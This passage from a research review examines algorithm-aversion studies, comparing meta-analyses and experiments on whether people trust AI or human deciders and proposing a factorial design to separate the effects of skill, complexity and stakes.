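| The same people judge both AI and a human | Worse | Worse (−0.38, against −0.19) | No clear difference |
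| Researchers measure behavior, not attitudes | Worse | No clear difference (−0.14, against −0.23) | Worse (by 0.27) |
| Participants earn rewards for doing well | Not tested | No clear difference (−0.16, against −0.22) | Better (by 0.36) |

The first row is consistent with people exaggerating the contrast between the two versions when they rate both. But people also choose between humans and machines outside experiments, so showing both is not always less realistic than showing only one.

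The disagreement about behavior partly depends on what the researchers adjusted for. Li and colleagues' raw averages, −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behavior, did not differ significantly. AI's clear disadvantage in behavior appeared only when they held other study features constant. Studies of behavior may more often include features that favor AI, such as rewards for accuracy. Someone predicting whether customers will use a new service would want to know which of those features it shares.

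Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. The tests of individual features of realism in their published output only weakly support this. Aversion was smaller in studies that used rewards or measured real behavior and slightly larger in field studies and studies with richer materials, but none of these differences was significant. Realistic features may have a clearer effect in combination, which separate tests can't show.

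There is also little realistic evidence to pool. Only 5% of Zehnle's results came from field settings, and 90% came from studies that used only text. In Li's data, seven of the 287 results came from real-world settings. Pooling many vignette experiments can give a precise estimate of how people react to vignettes, but it doesn't show whether they react the same way in real settings.

### New scenarios without a human decider

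Klein and colleagues tested the ideas of Lee and of Araujo and colleagues with new workplace scenarios, in two online experiments with 221 participants in Germany. In the first, participants imagined being selected by software that either sent the best applicant an employment contract or invited the best three to an interview. This difference in impact had no significant effect on perceived risk (p = 0.112).

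The contract was meant to represent high impact, but it was also better news than an interview. The seriousness of the decision may have raised perceived risk while the good news lowered it, and the two effects could have canceled out. The size of the difference is also unclear. The paper gives average risk scores of 48.57 for high impact and 70.21 for low impact, but that gap alone would produce more variation than the paper reports for the whole sample in its regression. At least one figure must be wrong or on a different scale.

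The second experiment compared full automation with automation that a human expert checked:

| Task | Trust, with human check | Trust, fully automated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance evaluation (human skill) | 4.09 | 4.25 | 0.523 |
| Assigning people to a project (mechanical) | 4.10 | 3.89 | 0.158 |

Human support did not significantly increase trust in either task. No version had a human deciding alone, so the experiment couldn't measure the gap that Lee measured, and its result doesn't contradict hers. Suppose participants would have given an unaided manager a trust score of 5.5 (an invented figure) for evaluating performance. Both versions with AI would then have scored about 1.3 points lower, a large aversion, but the experiment would have produced the same result. The test of impact has the same limitation.

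The scenarios may also have reassured people before they gave their ratings, because every version described the software as intelligent, reliable and transparent, with criteria that employees could inspect. The printed text for the "fully automatic" evaluation also describes the system at one point as deciding "semi-automatically", which could have blurred the contrast with the checked version. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a human check adds little trust when people have already read such assurances, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer a human.

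A resource-allocation experiment by Pfeuffer and colleagues also covers only AI systems. Its 929 participants judged four scenarios that ranged from more mechanical to more human. The type of task affected their views, but the strongest predictor of perceived fairness was whether the outcome was favorable, which is a good reason to hold outcomes constant when comparing tasks.

### Three features in one hiring decision

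Hiring and evaluating employees require human skill, are complex and have high stakes. Setting a travel allowance has none of these features, so comparing it with hiring changes all three at once.

If the features don't influence each other, the difference between the gaps for the two tasks is a sum:

change in gap = effect of human skill + effect of complexity + effect of stakes

In Lee's experiment, the gap was 1.82 points lower on the human-skill tasks than on the mechanical ones. The need for human skill could account for all of this difference. But if the human-skill tasks were also more complex and more important, each of these three features could account for about 0.6 points, or skill could have no effect. More participants wouldn't separate the three effects, because the experiment provides only one difference from which to estimate them.

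Nagtegaal's comparison of expenses with performance evaluations has the same problem. So would a study that used hiring as its high-stakes decision and shift scheduling as its low-stakes one. The three kinds of study can appear to confirm three different theories even though they make nearly the same comparison.

A meta-analysis can separate the effects of different features only if enough studies contain one without the others. If human skill and complexity correlate at 0.8 across studies, estimating their separate effects requires about 2.8 times as much data as if they were uncorrelated. Li and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap and found it modest among the features they coded. But they did not code human skill or complexity, so their check doesn't show whether those two can be separated.

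### A design that could separate the features

An experiment could vary the need for human skill, complexity, stakes and the decider independently, with two levels of each. Researchers call this a 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 design. It needs eight kinds of decision, each made by either a human or an algorithm. These are possible examples:

| Skill | Complexity | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Low | Calculating a travel allowance | Calculating a lifelong pension |
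| Mechanical | High | Choosing bus stops for new benches from passenger data, with no agreed priorities | Choosing towns for flood defenses from risk data, with no agreed priorities |
| Human | Low | Checking whether a trainee greeted a caller warmly | Checking whether an emergency caller sounds frightened |
| Human | High | Choosing the employee of the month | Choosing which employee to dismiss |

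The bus stop and flood defense tasks are complex because someone has to decide whose needs count most, even though most of the work is processing data. The phone call tasks need social understanding, but there is only one thing to judge.

To estimate the effect of stakes, researchers would average the algorithm-human gap over the four kinds of high-stakes decision and subtract the average for the four low-stakes kinds. Skill and complexity would be balanced across the two groups. The same data would give the effects of skill and complexity, and would show whether the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, higher stakes might increase aversion only when a decision is complex, which could explain some of the conflict between earlier studies.

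A separate group should first rate every scenario on all three features. People may insist that choosing which towns get flood defenses needs human judgment because the priorities are disputed. If they reject every example meant to be both mechanical and complex, they don't see skill and complexity as separate features, and researchers should stop treating the two as rival explanations.

Each kind of decision also needs several scenarios, because any single scenario has peculiarities. Suppose the gaps for scenarios of the same kind have a standard deviation of 0.3, similar to the variation that Qin and colleagues found among tasks where people appreciated AI. With two scenarios per kind, or 16 in all, the margin of error for each feature's effect would be about 0.3 standard deviations even with unlimited participants. With six per kind, or 48 in all, about 4,000 people who each rated one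 version would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Testing whether one feature's effect depends on another would take more scenarios and more participants.

The human should be equally qualified in every scenario and have the same authority as the algorithm. Either every scenario should state how accurate both deciders are or none should, and the outcomes should be equally welcome. Otherwise, the experiment would bring back the differences that the eight kinds of decision were meant to remove.

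### Whether people now expect more of AI

Most of the classic experiments predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. If people object to algorithms because they doubt what algorithms can do, those objections should weaken as people come to expect more of AI.

Zehnle and colleagues found a change in this direction. They separated people's judgments of AI, such as how competent it is, from their feelings about it and their behavior.

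| Publication period | All results | Thoughts | Feelings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

By the last period, people judged AI about as favorably as they judged humans, but they still felt worse about AI and were less willing to choose it. Doubts about ability therefore can't explain all of the remaining aversion.

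The earliest periods contain only 43 results in total, so the trend depends mainly on the change after 2019. Researchers may also have begun to study tasks for which people were always more open to AI. This shift is less likely to be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues still found an upward trend of 0.02 a year after adjusting for the features they coded. At that rate, the gap would rise by about 0.1 in five years (95% interval roughly 0.01 to 0.19).

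We can't learn much about the chatbot era from either trend. The newest articles in Zehnle's analysis date from 2023 and those in Qin's from 2022, and researchers usually run experiments some time before publishing them. Even *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, relies on Lee's data from 2016 as evidence that the type of decision matters.

More recent work still finds a preference for humans when decisions are serious. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make each of ten decisions, most involving serious risks. A strong majority preferred humans in every country. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) studied sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants and reports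 that people see a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's. The 2025 Hungarian experiment also fits this pattern, but Antoniou's experiment from the same year found no clear aversion to chatbots' answers to economic questions.

These results are compatible with a real rise in expectations. In the capability-personalization framework, better AI moves an impersonal task from the group with a gap of −0.47 to the one with a gap of +0.27. A personal task moves only from −0.36 to −0.43, which is no improvement at all. People could come to trust AI with sales forecasts and economic questions while still wanting a human judge. (The averages come from different tasks, so they can't predict how far opinion about any one task will move.)

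The framework may also need revising if AI becomes better at personal treatment. Its coders rated whether a task needed such treatment, not whether AI could provide it. In Zehnle's data, the gap was −0.13 when the AI recognized people's uniqueness and −0.24 when it didn't, but these two gaps did not differ significantly.

Researchers could cheaply find out what has changed by repeating Lee's pilot with a larger sample and asking another group to rate the fairness of her original scenarios. If people now expect software to screen resumes as well as a manager does, yet still consider it much less fair, doubts about its ability are not the main obstacle to accepting it.
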